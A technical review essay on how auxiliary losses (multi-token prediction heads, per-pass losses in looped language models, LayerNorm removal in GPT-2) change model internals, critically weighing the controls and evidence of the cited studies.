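Premakumar and colleagues suggested that self-predicting networks should also be easier for other networks to model. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested a version of this idea with image transformers. Some "sender" networks learned to predict their own attention while classifying images, with 5% of the loss's weight on that prediction. "Receiver" networks then had to distinguish a sender's real attention scores from shuffled copies. They were more accurate when the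 sender had learned to predict its own attention.

However, the two kinds of sender differed in more than their loss. The self-predicting senders also had a module that strengthened or suppressed parts of their attention. Farrell and colleagues recorded these senders' attention scores after the module had acted, but recorded raw scores for the ordinary senders. The module alone might make real scores easier to tell from shuffled ones. Training a sender with the module but without the prediction loss would test this.

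Recognising a network's attention pattern is also far from knowing what its components do. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) used a target closer to mechanism, the effects of interventions on the network's own components, to train a self-model. In a synthetic network with a known structure, the self-model identified components that could substitute for each other, but it didn't reliably find those that work only in combination.

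### Predicting tokens further ahead

Multi-token prediction is much more common in large models. Engineers adopted it to improve performance and generate text faster, and interpretability was not the aim. It is relevant here because it adds heads to a shared backbone and trains the backbone on their errors. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, writes the standard loss as

L = L_next + (λ/K) Σ L^(k), for k = 1 to K

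L_next is the ordinary next-token loss. At position t, extra head k predicts token t + k + 1, so the first extra head predicts the token after next.

There are two main designs. In Meta's, the heads work in parallel, each reading the backbone's final state. In DeepSeek's, the heads form a chain, each building on the state of the one before it. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle, 2026) calls this cascaded prediction. After training, engineers can discard the extra heads or use them for speculative decoding, in which the heads predict several tokens and the full model checks them together.

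Teoh trained models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the same data, with and without three chained prediction heads. The largest pair performed similarly, with perplexity on held-out text of 10.57 without the heads and 10.89 with them, and average benchmark accuracy of 56.75% and 56.80%. But the effective rank of the output layer, roughly the number of directions it uses, was 496 without the heads and 131 with them. The logit lens applies this layer to intermediate states, so if its results differ between the two models, the difference could come from the output layer rather than the intermediate states.

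To find the cause, Teoh split the gradient from each extra head into two parts. Let p be the head's prediction of a token, q the model's own next-token prediction once it reaches that point in the text, and x the token that actually occurs. The head's error is then

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part pulls the head towards the model's own later prediction. The second part is the error in that later prediction, and it made up about 80% of the gradient that reached the backbone from the extra heads. Moving the backbone's final state a small step along this second part made next-token prediction worse. When Teoh removed it from the gradient to the heads and backbone but left the output layer's gradient unchanged, the effective rank recovered to 437. Most of the loss of rank therefore came from how the added gradient trained the heads and backbone, even though the rank was measured on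 the output layer.

This is good evidence of an internal change that test scores would not reveal, but it doesn't show which attention heads or circuits changed. The studies of planning are more useful for that.

### The planning horizon

A model trained to predict only the next token might do little to prepare for later ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) examines how far ahead models prepare, and whether training them to predict several tokens makes them prepare further ahead. It uses transformers the size of GPT-3 Small, trained to predict either the next token or several tokens with parallel heads.

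The raw activations were too large to compare directly, so the team compressed them. For each prompt, one small network converted all the activations below the last layer into one of 256 codes, and another converted the final-layer state at each later position into one of 64 codes. The team then computed the mutual information between the two codes for each later position. They divided each value by the largest in the same analysis, so the results show only how the information is spread over later positions, not the total amount.

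On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within 10 tokens. With multi-token training it fell slightly more slowly. On the other task, finding a path between two nodes of a graph, the information did not steadily decay, and multi-token training spread it slightly more evenly across the steps of the longer paths.

Each graph had two correct paths and at least one decoy, so the team could also test whether the model's state at the end of the prompt held information about the correct path the model did not choose. The table gives the ratio of that information to the information about a decoy.

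| | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths, accuracy | 92% ± 3 | 88% ± 5 |
| Short paths, ratio | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 6.29 ± 0.17 |
| Long paths, accuracy | 60% ± 1 | 85% ± 2 |
| Long paths, ratio | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 1.82 ± 0.27 |

In their introduction, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that multi-token training modestly reduces short-sightedness, but in their conclusion they report no consistent differences. The conclusion fits these results better, since the ratio moves in opposite directions on the two tasks. The models differ most clearly in accuracy on long paths, where at least a quarter of the graphs must have been solved by only one of the models.

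The method could easily miss a change of mechanism, because a choice among 256 codes carries at most 8 bits, while the activations for a short-path prompt contain about 590,000 numbers on average. Information about later tokens also doesn't prove that the model is planning. The prompt contains the whole graph, and later states depend on that graph, so the activations would share some information with later states even if the model worked out each step only when it reached it. The team therefore uses mutual information to make comparisons, not to measure planning directly.

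The comparison between the two kinds of model may also be uneven. According to the appendix's equations, every prediction head in the multi-token model, including the next-token head, has its own transformer layer. That model would then have a transformer layer between its "final-layer" state and its prediction, which the ordinary model doesn't have.

### How a second token changes what the backbone learns

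Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, looked at the weights themselves. Their models learned paths through a fixed graph and then had to find paths between new pairs of nodes. For the mathematics, they simplified the transformer until its score for moving to node k was a sum of two table entries:

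score(k) = M(current node, k) + V(target, k)

Table M records which nodes share an edge, and table V records which nodes lead to the target. A third table, T, converts these scores into a prediction for the step after next.

Suppose the training data include the path A → B → C → D, with D as the target. Another node, X, also has an edge to C but never appears on a training path to D. At A, the next-token loss rewards only B. The second-token loss rewards predicting C two steps ahead, and its gradient passes back through T to every node with an edge to C, including X. This gradient raises V(D, X), which correctly records that X leads to D. It also raises M(A, X), which is wrong if A has no edge to X.

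The trained weights agreed with this analysis when the team fixed T to the graph's true edges:

| Table | Relations the next-token loss teaches | Relations the second-token loss could add | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (edges) | 1.90 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| V (nodes that lead to the target) | 0.63 | 0.34 | −0.01 |

The second-token loss seems to have taught the backbone many true relations, but also some weak false ones. A next-token model's values for the same entries would have been a better control than the "other" entries, but the result is still unusually direct evidence that an extra head can add new content to a backbone.

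The effect on accuracy depended on the design. Zhong and colleagues tested one-layer transformers on 100-node graphs and grouped the test pairs by how many steps the model had to combine beyond what the training paths showed.

| Extra steps to combine | Next token only | Two tokens, Meta's design | Two tokens, DeepSeek's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 85.5% | 88.8% |
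| 2 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 36.1% | 31.9% |

On graphs of 300 nodes, a basic two-token model scored 50.1% on pairs needing two extra steps, while the next-token model scored 56.2%. When both models were widened from 120 to 320 dimensions per state, the two-token model did better, with 57.5% against 55.9%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the two losses conflict when the network has too little capacity for both. If so, the effect of adding a head depends on the size of the backbone as well as on the head.

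### Working backwards from the goal

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most striking difference in mechanism in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained transformers with 8 layers and 25 million parameters on star graphs, in which five paths leave a central start node and only one reaches the goal. The first step is the hard one because each later node has only one way forward.

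The next-token model reached 97% accuracy in training but only 20% on new graphs, the same as choosing one of the five paths at random. At the hard step, it attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. The model trained to predict three tokens reached 100% on new graphs and attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4. Huang and colleagues infer that this model works backwards from the goal.

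Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer model and a graph whose paths have three nodes. The prompt ends with the goal followed by the start node, and the next token should be the middle node. The position just before the start node always holds the goal, never the middle node, so early in training the next-token loss pushes layer 1's attention away from the goal. The token after next is the goal, so the loss on that token pushes attention towards it. Once layer 1 retrieves the goal, layer 2 can learn to find the edge that leads there. The same network can represent this solution under either loss, but they prove that the next-token gradient initially points away from it.

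In the simplified model, though, the extra head reads only the output of layer 1, so it is an early exit that predicts a later token. The extra heads in Meta's and DeepSeek's designs read the backbone's final output, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. The evidence from the full 8-layer models consists of attention maps averaged over attention heads, without ablations.

The experiment also compares a model that solved the task with one that didn't, so they would be expected to work differently. A next-token model that succeeds may well work backwards too. In the study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, next-token models found 92% of short paths, and their state at the end of the prompt held more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, which the team compares to working backwards from the goal. Multi-token training may therefore sometimes make it easier to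 learn a strategy that next-token models can also learn. Ablating the heads that attend to the goal in two equally accurate models would be a good way to test this.

### Deployed models may already have extra heads

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight large language model, was trained this way. According to *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026), it had one extra prediction head, which is discarded when the model generates text. The head's effect on the backbone remains, as with GoogLeNet's discarded classifiers. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 among the other models trained with multi-token prediction.

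Most of these experiments use a plain next-token model as the baseline, but some models in use are trained with extra prediction heads. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 and a different one in DeepSeek-V3 can't assume that size or data explains the difference, because DeepSeek-V3's extra head might. However, small models trained with three heads at full weight, like Teoh's, may exaggerate the effect of DeepSeek-V3's single head.

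Training with multi-token prediction may not last, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaced it with a separate module, trained afterwards, that drafts tokens for speculative decoding. Comparing models released before and after that change would not isolate the effect of the heads, because the models may also differ in other ways. Teoh's matched models suit that comparison better, and running the same ablations on each would show whether the extra heads changed more than the output layer.

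## Looped language models with a loss on every pass

A looped language model applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts a token. Each application is a pass, and its output is the input to the next pass. Looping makes the computation deeper without adding weights. It also suits intermediate losses, because every pass ends at the same layer, so the model's output layer can turn the state after each pass into a prediction.

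*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, the best-known looped model with a loss on every pass. Its 24-layer version (1.4 billion parameters) and 48-layer version (2.6 billion) both run their whole stack of layers four times. Its designers claim that the intermediate losses make its internal states faithful, so it is a good test of what such losses can guarantee.

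### How Ouro learns

After pass t, the output layer predicts the next token, which gives a loss L_t. A small exit gate also reads the state and outputs a probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability of reaching pass t and stopping at it is

p_t = λ_t (1 − λ_1) … (1 − λ_(t−1))

and the last pass takes whatever probability remains. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 on the first three passes, the four stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. These become the weights on the losses:

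L = Σ p_t L_t − β H(p), for t = 1 to 4

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal, so the second term discourages the gate from putting all the weight on one pass. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ouro-style run in which this term was too weak and the gate soon learned to stop after the first pass. Later passes then received no gradient, and the model went on training as an ordinary transformer, with a prediction loss that looked normal throughout.

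With equal weights on the four passes, the first three account for 75% of Ouro's prediction loss, while the added losses in Kerce's small model accounted for 20%. Ouro's losses also train more of the model, because every layer runs on every pass, so all four losses train even the last layer.

After pretraining, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. The gate was a detached head at that stage, but the four losses had already shaped the backbone.

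### The claim of a faithful snapshot

Zhu and colleagues argue that reading each intermediate state as text "provides a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents", because the loss directly supervises that state. This would be valuable if true, since the reasoning that ordinary models write out can be a justification for an answer they have already reached.

They count reasoning steps as faithful only if the steps are correct and the answer depends on them, so that changing an intermediate state changes the answer. However, they write that they cannot manipulate Ouro's latent process, and they offer an observational test instead. They gave the 1.4B model 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, asked whether the questions in each pair meant the same thing, and compared the answers after different passes. The answers after the second and third passes matched on 551 pairs, while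 those after the second and fourth matched on only 361. Linear probes on the state at the end of one pass could not reliably predict the next pass's answer. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning, a probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly, which suggests that the written reasoning barely affected the answer.

The test shows that Ouro's answer changes between passes, but not that the later answer depends on the earlier one. The two could differ even if the later pass made no use of the earlier answer. Gupta and colleagues found that early predictions in ordinary transformers change too, and that doesn't prove those predictions were steps in the model's reasoning.

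The figure of 361 is oddly low, because unrelated yes-or-no guesses should agree about half the time if both answers are equally common. Agreement of 36% suggests that the second and fourth passes lean towards opposite answers. A general shift from "yes" to "no" could cause that without any further processing of the individual questions.

### What a readout can miss

A state can also affect later computation in ways that the loss on its readout does not measure. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) gives the example of the state's size. Many models rescale the state to a standard size just before the output layer, so the states (3, 4) and (30, 40) give the same prediction and the same loss. But the next pass adds its result to the original state, not the rescaled one. If it adds (1, −1) to each, the first becomes (4, 3), which clearly changes its direction, and the second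 becomes (31, 39), which hardly does. Two states with identical readouts can therefore lead to different predictions one pass later.

Sharma and Vu trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters without normalisation between passes. The size of the final state grew into the thousands or tens of thousands, despite a loss on every pass. Ouro normalises its residual stream, so it may not have this problem, but the result undermines the general argument that supervising a state makes its readout a faithful representation of it.

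A model does not necessarily use the information that a researcher can decode from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models that complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sets. A clear change in the readout can also have little effect on the model's answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), replacing one attention output with the same component's output on another prompt clearly moved the readout towards that prompt's language. This switched the model's answer in only 1 of 80 pairs, while replacing the whole residual stream at the same layer switched it in 29.

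Testing whether a model uses a state therefore requires an intervention. Looped models are well suited to this because a researcher can stop after any pass, swap in the state from another prompt, and run the remaining passes. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) did this with small looped transformers that follow chains of relations, such as "the teacher of the instructor of A", and were trained with a loss only on the final answer. In one design, the correct intermediate person or object could still be decoded at every pass using the model's output layer. When the team swapped in a state from another chain, the model applied the original chain's next relation to the other chain's entity. In a second design, a swap partway through a 14-step chain changed the final answer to the one implied by the new state in 73% of cases.

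*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with ten-step chains. After a state swap at any of the first four passes, the new final answer almost never appeared before the fifth pass, and then appeared in 77% to 98% of cases. The new answer wasn't simply copied to the output, so the swapped state must have been used in further computation.

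These experiments provide the evidence that Zhu and colleagues' definition requires, though in much smaller models. Liang and colleagues also show that intermediate states can be readable and causally important without a loss applied directly to them. But their models sometimes reached correct answers through shortcuts, without representing every intermediate step.

Intermediate losses may sometimes only make existing steps easier to read. In the small looped models studied in *Inside the Loop* (2026), the logit lens revealed every step of a task in only one training run per setting, while linear probes could decode every step in most runs of at least one setting. The paper suggests this gap partly explains why earlier researchers, who used lenses without probes, found little step-by-step reasoning in the looped model Huginn.

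### When predictions settle in eight looped models

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues compared eight released models in October 2026 (*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, 2026). For each answer token, they recorded the first pass after which the model's top prediction no longer changed.

| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Prompt supplied again on every pass | Passes in training | Loss on every pass | Tokens settled after the first pass |
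|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro (two sizes, each with a "Thinking" version) | 0, 24 or 48, 0 | No | 4 | Yes | 76–89% |
| Parcae | 8, 8, 8 | Yes | Random, mean 8 | Unconfirmed | 76–89% |
| Rec-OLMo | 4, 6, 4 | Yes | Random, mean 16 | No | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | 2, 25, 1 | No | Up to 20 | Unconfirmed | 33% |
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | Yes | Random, mean 32 | No | 33% |

The entries on the loss come from other papers. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Ouro has a loss on every pass and Huginn only on the last. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes looped models converted from OLMo-2 and Llama, a group that includes Rec-OLMo, as having a loss only on the final pass.

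Rec-OLMo was trained without a loss on every pass and settled about as early as Ouro, so early settling doesn't require that loss. Huginn, also trained without it, settled late. The comparison can't show whether the loss contributes to early settling in Ouro, because the models also differ in architecture, size, training data and whether they receive the prompt again on each pass.

Even the division between a loss on every pass and a final loss is less sharp than it sounds. Huginn and Rec-OLMo train with a random number of passes, so different passes take turns at being the last. If P(r) is the probability of stopping after r passes, the average loss over training is

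Σ P(r) L_r

which has the same form as Ouro's weighted sum. With a mean of 32 passes, however, Huginn's first pass is rarely the last one and so gets very little weight.

The length of a pass also matters. One pass through Huginn, including the layers before and after the loop, runs only 8 layers, compared with 14 for Rec-OLMo, 24 for Parcae and at least 24 for Ouro. Huginn needed 8 to 11 passes to settle 90% of its tokens, but that is only 36 to 48 layers, or at most two passes through the smaller Ouro, so Huginn doesn't settle unusually late when measured in layers. LoopUS doesn't fit this explanation, since its first pass runs 28 layers and settles only 33% of tokens, although the second brings the figure to 96%.

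### What later passes add

Early settling does not mean that Ouro's later passes are unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues tested accuracy after different numbers of passes, including more than the four used in training:

| Model and test | 1 pass | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
| Ouro 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 66.8% |

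OlympiadBench contains competition problems with long solutions. If later passes change one token in ten, a 500-token solution contains about 50 changes, any of which could decide whether it is correct. The model can therefore fail almost every problem when stopped after the first pass, even though later passes leave most tokens unchanged.

Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar peak when they scored the models' predictions of the next token in the prompt. The larger base model was most accurate at pass 4 and the smaller at pass 3 or 4, and both got worse when run for six passes. Huginn improved from 45% to 62% and never declined. The Thinking versions of Ouro, which share the base models' architecture but were trained further on worked solutions, usually predicted the prompt best at pass 1 or 2. So the number of passes a model needs depends on its later training, the task, and where its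 designers placed the losses in pretraining.

Marchenko and colleagues trained a 24-layer looped model in Ouro's style and, as a control that the released models lack, an ordinary model with the same layers on the same data.

| Test | Ordinary model | Looped, 1 pass | Looped, 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 69.1% | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| MMLU | 46.5% | 40.8% | 56.8% |
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score) | 38.6 | 22.2 | 60.6 |

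The looped model's first pass uses as many layers as the whole ordinary model but does worse on all three tests, so the looped model isn't an ordinary model with extra passes added. Its weights have to serve all four passes, and the first pass leaves work for the later ones even though it has its own loss. The experiment changes looping and the intermediate losses together, so it can't separate their effects.

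### Fixed points

A fixed point is a state that another pass leaves unchanged. For example, if each pass halves a number and adds 1, then 10 becomes 6, then 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching the fixed point 2. A looped model that reaches a fixed point can run more passes without changing its answer.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in Ouro 1.4B, Huginn, Parcae and a looped model converted from Llama. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far its earlier states were from its final state. Three models converged quickly, with each layer in the loop approaching its own fixed point, but Ouro kept drifting.

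A second experiment points to the architecture as the cause of Ouro's instability, although Ouro is also the model known to have a loss on every pass. Blayney and colleagues built 12-layer looped models with random weights, so no loss had influenced them. Every design was unstable unless it received the original input again on each pass, and Ouro doesn't receive it. Models with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers were unstable even when they received the input again.

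Model size also affects whether a token's state settles. Olszowiec and colleagues used a looser test, counting a state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first. By that measure, 93–96% of tokens settled in Ouro 2.6B but only 10–19% in Ouro 1.4B, although both models were trained with the same kind of loss.

Blayney and colleagues then isolated stability in small versions of Parcae. They wrote the update from one pass to the next as

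x_next = ρx + Be + R(x, e)

In this equation, x is the state, e is the embedded prompt, B is a learned matrix, and R is everything the layers add. The number ρ sets how much of the old state carries over. Leaving R aside, a disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size on each pass when ρ = 0.25, and never shrinks when ρ = 1. The team trained models with several values of ρ and otherwise nearly identical recipes, using at most 16 passes. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training depth. With ρ = 0.25, both stayed steady up to 128 passes. No one has published an equally controlled experiment on how the intermediate loss in Ouro affects the model internally.

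### Stages of processing

Despite these differences, the looped models often divide their work among layers much as ordinary models do. Earlier researchers described three broad stages in ordinary transformers. Attention first mixes information across tokens, the middle layers build representations useful for many tasks, and the last layers refine the next-token prediction.

To compare the first stage, Blayney and colleagues computed a mixing score for each layer:

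mixing score = average over positions i of H_i / log i

H_i is the entropy of the attention from position i, and log i is its maximum over i available tokens. Attention to a single token scores 0, and equal attention to all i tokens scores 1. A head that splits its attention equally between two of four tokens scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5.

Within each pass, Ouro's mixing scores rise and fall with depth much as they do across a whole Llama model, even though Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro from scratch as a looped model. The converted Llama keeps the stages of the original model. Parcae closely resembles a control model with the same number of parameters trained with only one pass. This last match is the most convincing because the two models share an architecture and their profile differs from that of older language models, so a generic similarity among all transformers would not explain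 it.

Huginn's profile matches none of the ordinary models that Blayney and colleagues examined, so not every transformer passes by this measure. They attribute the mismatch to Huginn's repeated normalisation, which suppresses the very large activations that normally accompany these stages. When they ablated the MLP that produces such activations in an ordinary model, the model's stages also changed.

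Reusing the last layer also has a drawback in Ouro. In later passes, logit-lens accuracy starts high, falls, and rises again, as early layers move the state out of the format the output layer can read and later layers move it back. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to the lack of separate layers after the loop. The loss on every pass rewards a readable state at the end of each pass, but the cycle may occur without it, because the shared last layer has to prepare the final prediction and would probably convert the state on earlier passes as well.

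The matching profiles are good evidence that a coarse division of labour can survive a large change to a model, which in Ouro's case includes a loss on every pass. They don't show that the same heads or circuits survive. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found a difference at that finer level. They trained an ordinary 36-layer model and a looped model that also runs 36 layers per token, using the same text in the same order for both. They ablated induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. This hurt the looped model's performance more, both on tasks with a few worked examples and in predicting later tokens. A head inside the loop runs twice per token, which could explain part of the difference.

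### Sudden jumps in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Averages across many inputs can also hide how a looped model reaches an individual answer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small looped network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. It is trained with a loss after every pass, but gradients don't flow between passes. This resembles how Moon and colleagues trained language models in separate blocks, except that HRM reuses the same weights in every pass.

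*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that HRM's average error falls smoothly from pass to pass, as it would if each pass improved the answer a little. But on a single hard puzzle, the error usually drops at first, stays flat for many passes, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The average can still fall smoothly because different puzzles are solved on different passes. If ten puzzles each jump to the solution on a different pass, their average error falls by a tenth of its starting value each time. The smooth gains of Ouro and Huginn over many test questions are therefore no evidence that each answer improves gradually.

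Ren and Liu describe HRM as guessing, and attribute this partly to its training. The loss trains each pass to produce the full solution and doesn't reward it for preparing a better state for the next pass. They also found that HRM often failed to keep a correct solution. On puzzles with just one row or one cell missing, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and it never solved some puzzles with a single empty cell.

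Adding easier puzzles to the training data eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. The model still had a loss on every pass and a blocked gradient, so those features alone can't explain the instability. Testing whether these features cause the sudden jumps would require training HRM with the gradient running through all its passes, and then again with only a final loss.

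### Changing only the intermediate loss

Le and colleagues describe an experiment by Bae and colleagues that comes close to isolating the effect of the loss in language models. It used a Gemma model converted to run its layers twice. Bae and colleagues varied the weight of the first exit's loss while keeping the final loss's weight at 1, and trained the model on 15 billion more tokens each time.

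| Weight of the first exit's loss | Accuracy at the first exit | Accuracy at the final exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

Increasing the weight thirtyfold raised accuracy at the first exit by 6.4 points and barely affected the final answer. *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) also compares a final loss with two ways of weighting losses on every pass, and both weightings gave better benchmark scores. Both results are test scores, which don't reveal mechanisms.

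A direct test would be to train two looped models from the same starting weights, with both always running four passes. One would be trained with equally weighted losses on all four passes, and the other with a loss on only the final pass. Training new probes on each model would show whether both contain the same intermediate information, and swapping hidden states between prompts would show whether both use it. Each kind of model would need to be trained with several seeds.

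The closest look so far at the intermediate state itself comes from a failed run by Marchenko and colleagues. They were converting Qwen3-1.7B into a model with three passes, and the exit gate gave the middle pass almost no weight in the loss. The loss on that pass's readout rose to about 10 nats, not far below the roughly 12 that uniform guessing over Qwen3's vocabulary would give. In later training they guaranteed every pass at least 1.7% of the total loss weight, and the middle loss stayed low. The failed run also had small parameter adjustments specific to each pass, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the loss. If the loss was responsible, a very small loss weight is enough to make a state readable, so readability is weak evidence that the loss has changed much else in the model.

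## Removing layer normalisation from a trained GPT-2

Most of the changes described so far add losses or heads and shape a network from early in its training. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) instead used a short period of fine-tuning to remove layer normalisation from trained GPT-2 models of all four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They removed it because it makes effects inside a model hard to trace. Fine-tuning briefly should alter a model less than training a new one from scratch, and the components probably stay in the same positions, as in the mixed regime for early exits. Of the transparent versions of a model, this one should therefore be the most likely to work like the original.

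### Why the division gets in the way

The equations for a transformer layer in the first section leave out a step. Before attention or an MLP reads the residual stream, and again before the output layer reads it, the model normalises the vector:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, while γ and β are learned lists of numbers that rescale and shift each entry. Layer normalisation keeps training stable, and nearly every large language model uses it or something very similar. A researcher can absorb the subtraction, γ and β into the neighbouring weights, but not the division, because σ depends on everything that earlier components have added to the vector.

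Suppose component A writes (3, −3, 3, −3) and component B writes (4, 4, −4, −4). Their sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), which has a standard deviation of 5. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so A's pattern ends up with a size of 3/5 = 0.6. If a researcher removes B, the standard deviation falls to 3 and A's pattern grows to 1. In an ablation study this would look like self-repair, even though no component has changed what it writes.

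Researchers usually get around the problem by "freezing" σ, or treating it as a constant during the analysis. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, asked whether one could instead make σ constant in the model itself. Until then, the only language models without normalisation were tiny, such as a four-layer model trained on children's stories.

### One block at a time

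The replacement, which Baroni and colleagues call FakeLN, is the same formula with a fixed number in place of σ:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

The constant σ̄ is the average standard deviation over many tokens. When Heimersheim froze σ at this value in every normalisation in GPT-2 Small at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give about 10.8. He had reason to think freezing could work, since σ varies little between inputs except at the first token of a sequence and at end-of-text markers.

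The team therefore removed the normalisations one by one and let the model adjust after each. In GPT-2 Small, they began with 20 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They then replaced the normalisation before each MLP, one layer every two steps, and after that the one feeding the attention heads' queries and keys. They allowed three steps per layer for the normalisation on the path that supplies the content the heads copy, because it was more delicate. They removed the final normalisation at step 104 and kept the model from step 300, after about 157 million tokens. GPT-2 XL needed 800 steps.

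They also added a loss to keep the fine-tuning stable:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

The auxiliary loss penalises each token whose standard deviation σ, measured just before the output layer, is far from the typical value σ̂. Its gradient reaches the whole backbone, as with the intermediate losses in earlier sections, so the finished model differs from the original in more than the missing division by σ.

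### What the control reveals

As a control, the team fine-tuned a second copy of each model for the same number of steps with the same learning-rate schedule, but kept its normalisation and did not add the extra loss. For GPT-2 Small, removing normalisation cancelled most of the improvement from fine-tuning. On OpenWebText, the text used for fine-tuning, the original model's loss was 3.101, the control's was 3.013, and the model without normalisation had a loss of 3.080. Without the control, removing normalisation would seem to have improved the model.

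Most of the headline results come from a filtered version of The Pile, a large and varied text collection:

| Model | Original | Control | Without normalisation | Increase over original | Increase over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

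Baroni and colleagues measure their reported loss increase of 0.03 to 0.1 against the original model. In GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone accounts for nearly all of the increase. Fine-tuning for longer did not close the remaining gap to the control. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05 is roughly what would result from training a model with 93 million parameters instead of 117 million.

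The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without normalisation, but Heimersheim's failed attempt to freeze everything at once shows that the original model depends on it. So it doesn't follow that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", as Baroni and colleagues conclude. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the 2026 conference version, concludes more cautiously in its abstract that normalisation is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

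### Three very bad sequences

The results also depend on the filter, which drops sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as tabs and certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, removing layer normalisation raised GPT-2 XL's average loss from 2.44 to 130, but its median loss only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the increase in the average. In each, the problem started when a line break came before a form feed, a tab or another line break, a combination absent from the fine-tuning text. Losses on single tokens then reached up to 5 million.

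The original model could not fail this badly, because its final layer normalisation always gives the output layer a vector of about the same length, which limits how large the logits can get. The modified model uses a fixed scale instead, so an unusually large state produces unusually large logits, and the model can assign a near-zero probability to the token that comes next. Someone using the modified model to study ordinary prose would probably never notice this problem, but the model would be a poor guide to how GPT-2 XL handles computer code.

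### Which methods improve

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to the logits through its own output alone. It takes what the component wrote, divides by the σ from the intact run, and applies the output layer. The exact direct effect requires subtracting the component's output from the final state and normalising again:

direct effect of c = LN(r)·W − LN(r − c)·W

Here r is the final state, c is what the component wrote, and W is the output layer. In the example above, if a token's logit depends only on A's pattern, direct logit attribution gives B an effect of zero, because B wrote nothing in that pattern. But B shrinks A's pattern from 1 to 0.6, so B's true direct effect is −0.4.

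Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences. The average error, as a share of the average true effect, was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without normalisation. The confidence intervals for the original and the control are wide and overlap, so the control may be no worse than the original. The error without normalisation is necessarily zero because the two formulas are identical when the scale is constant.

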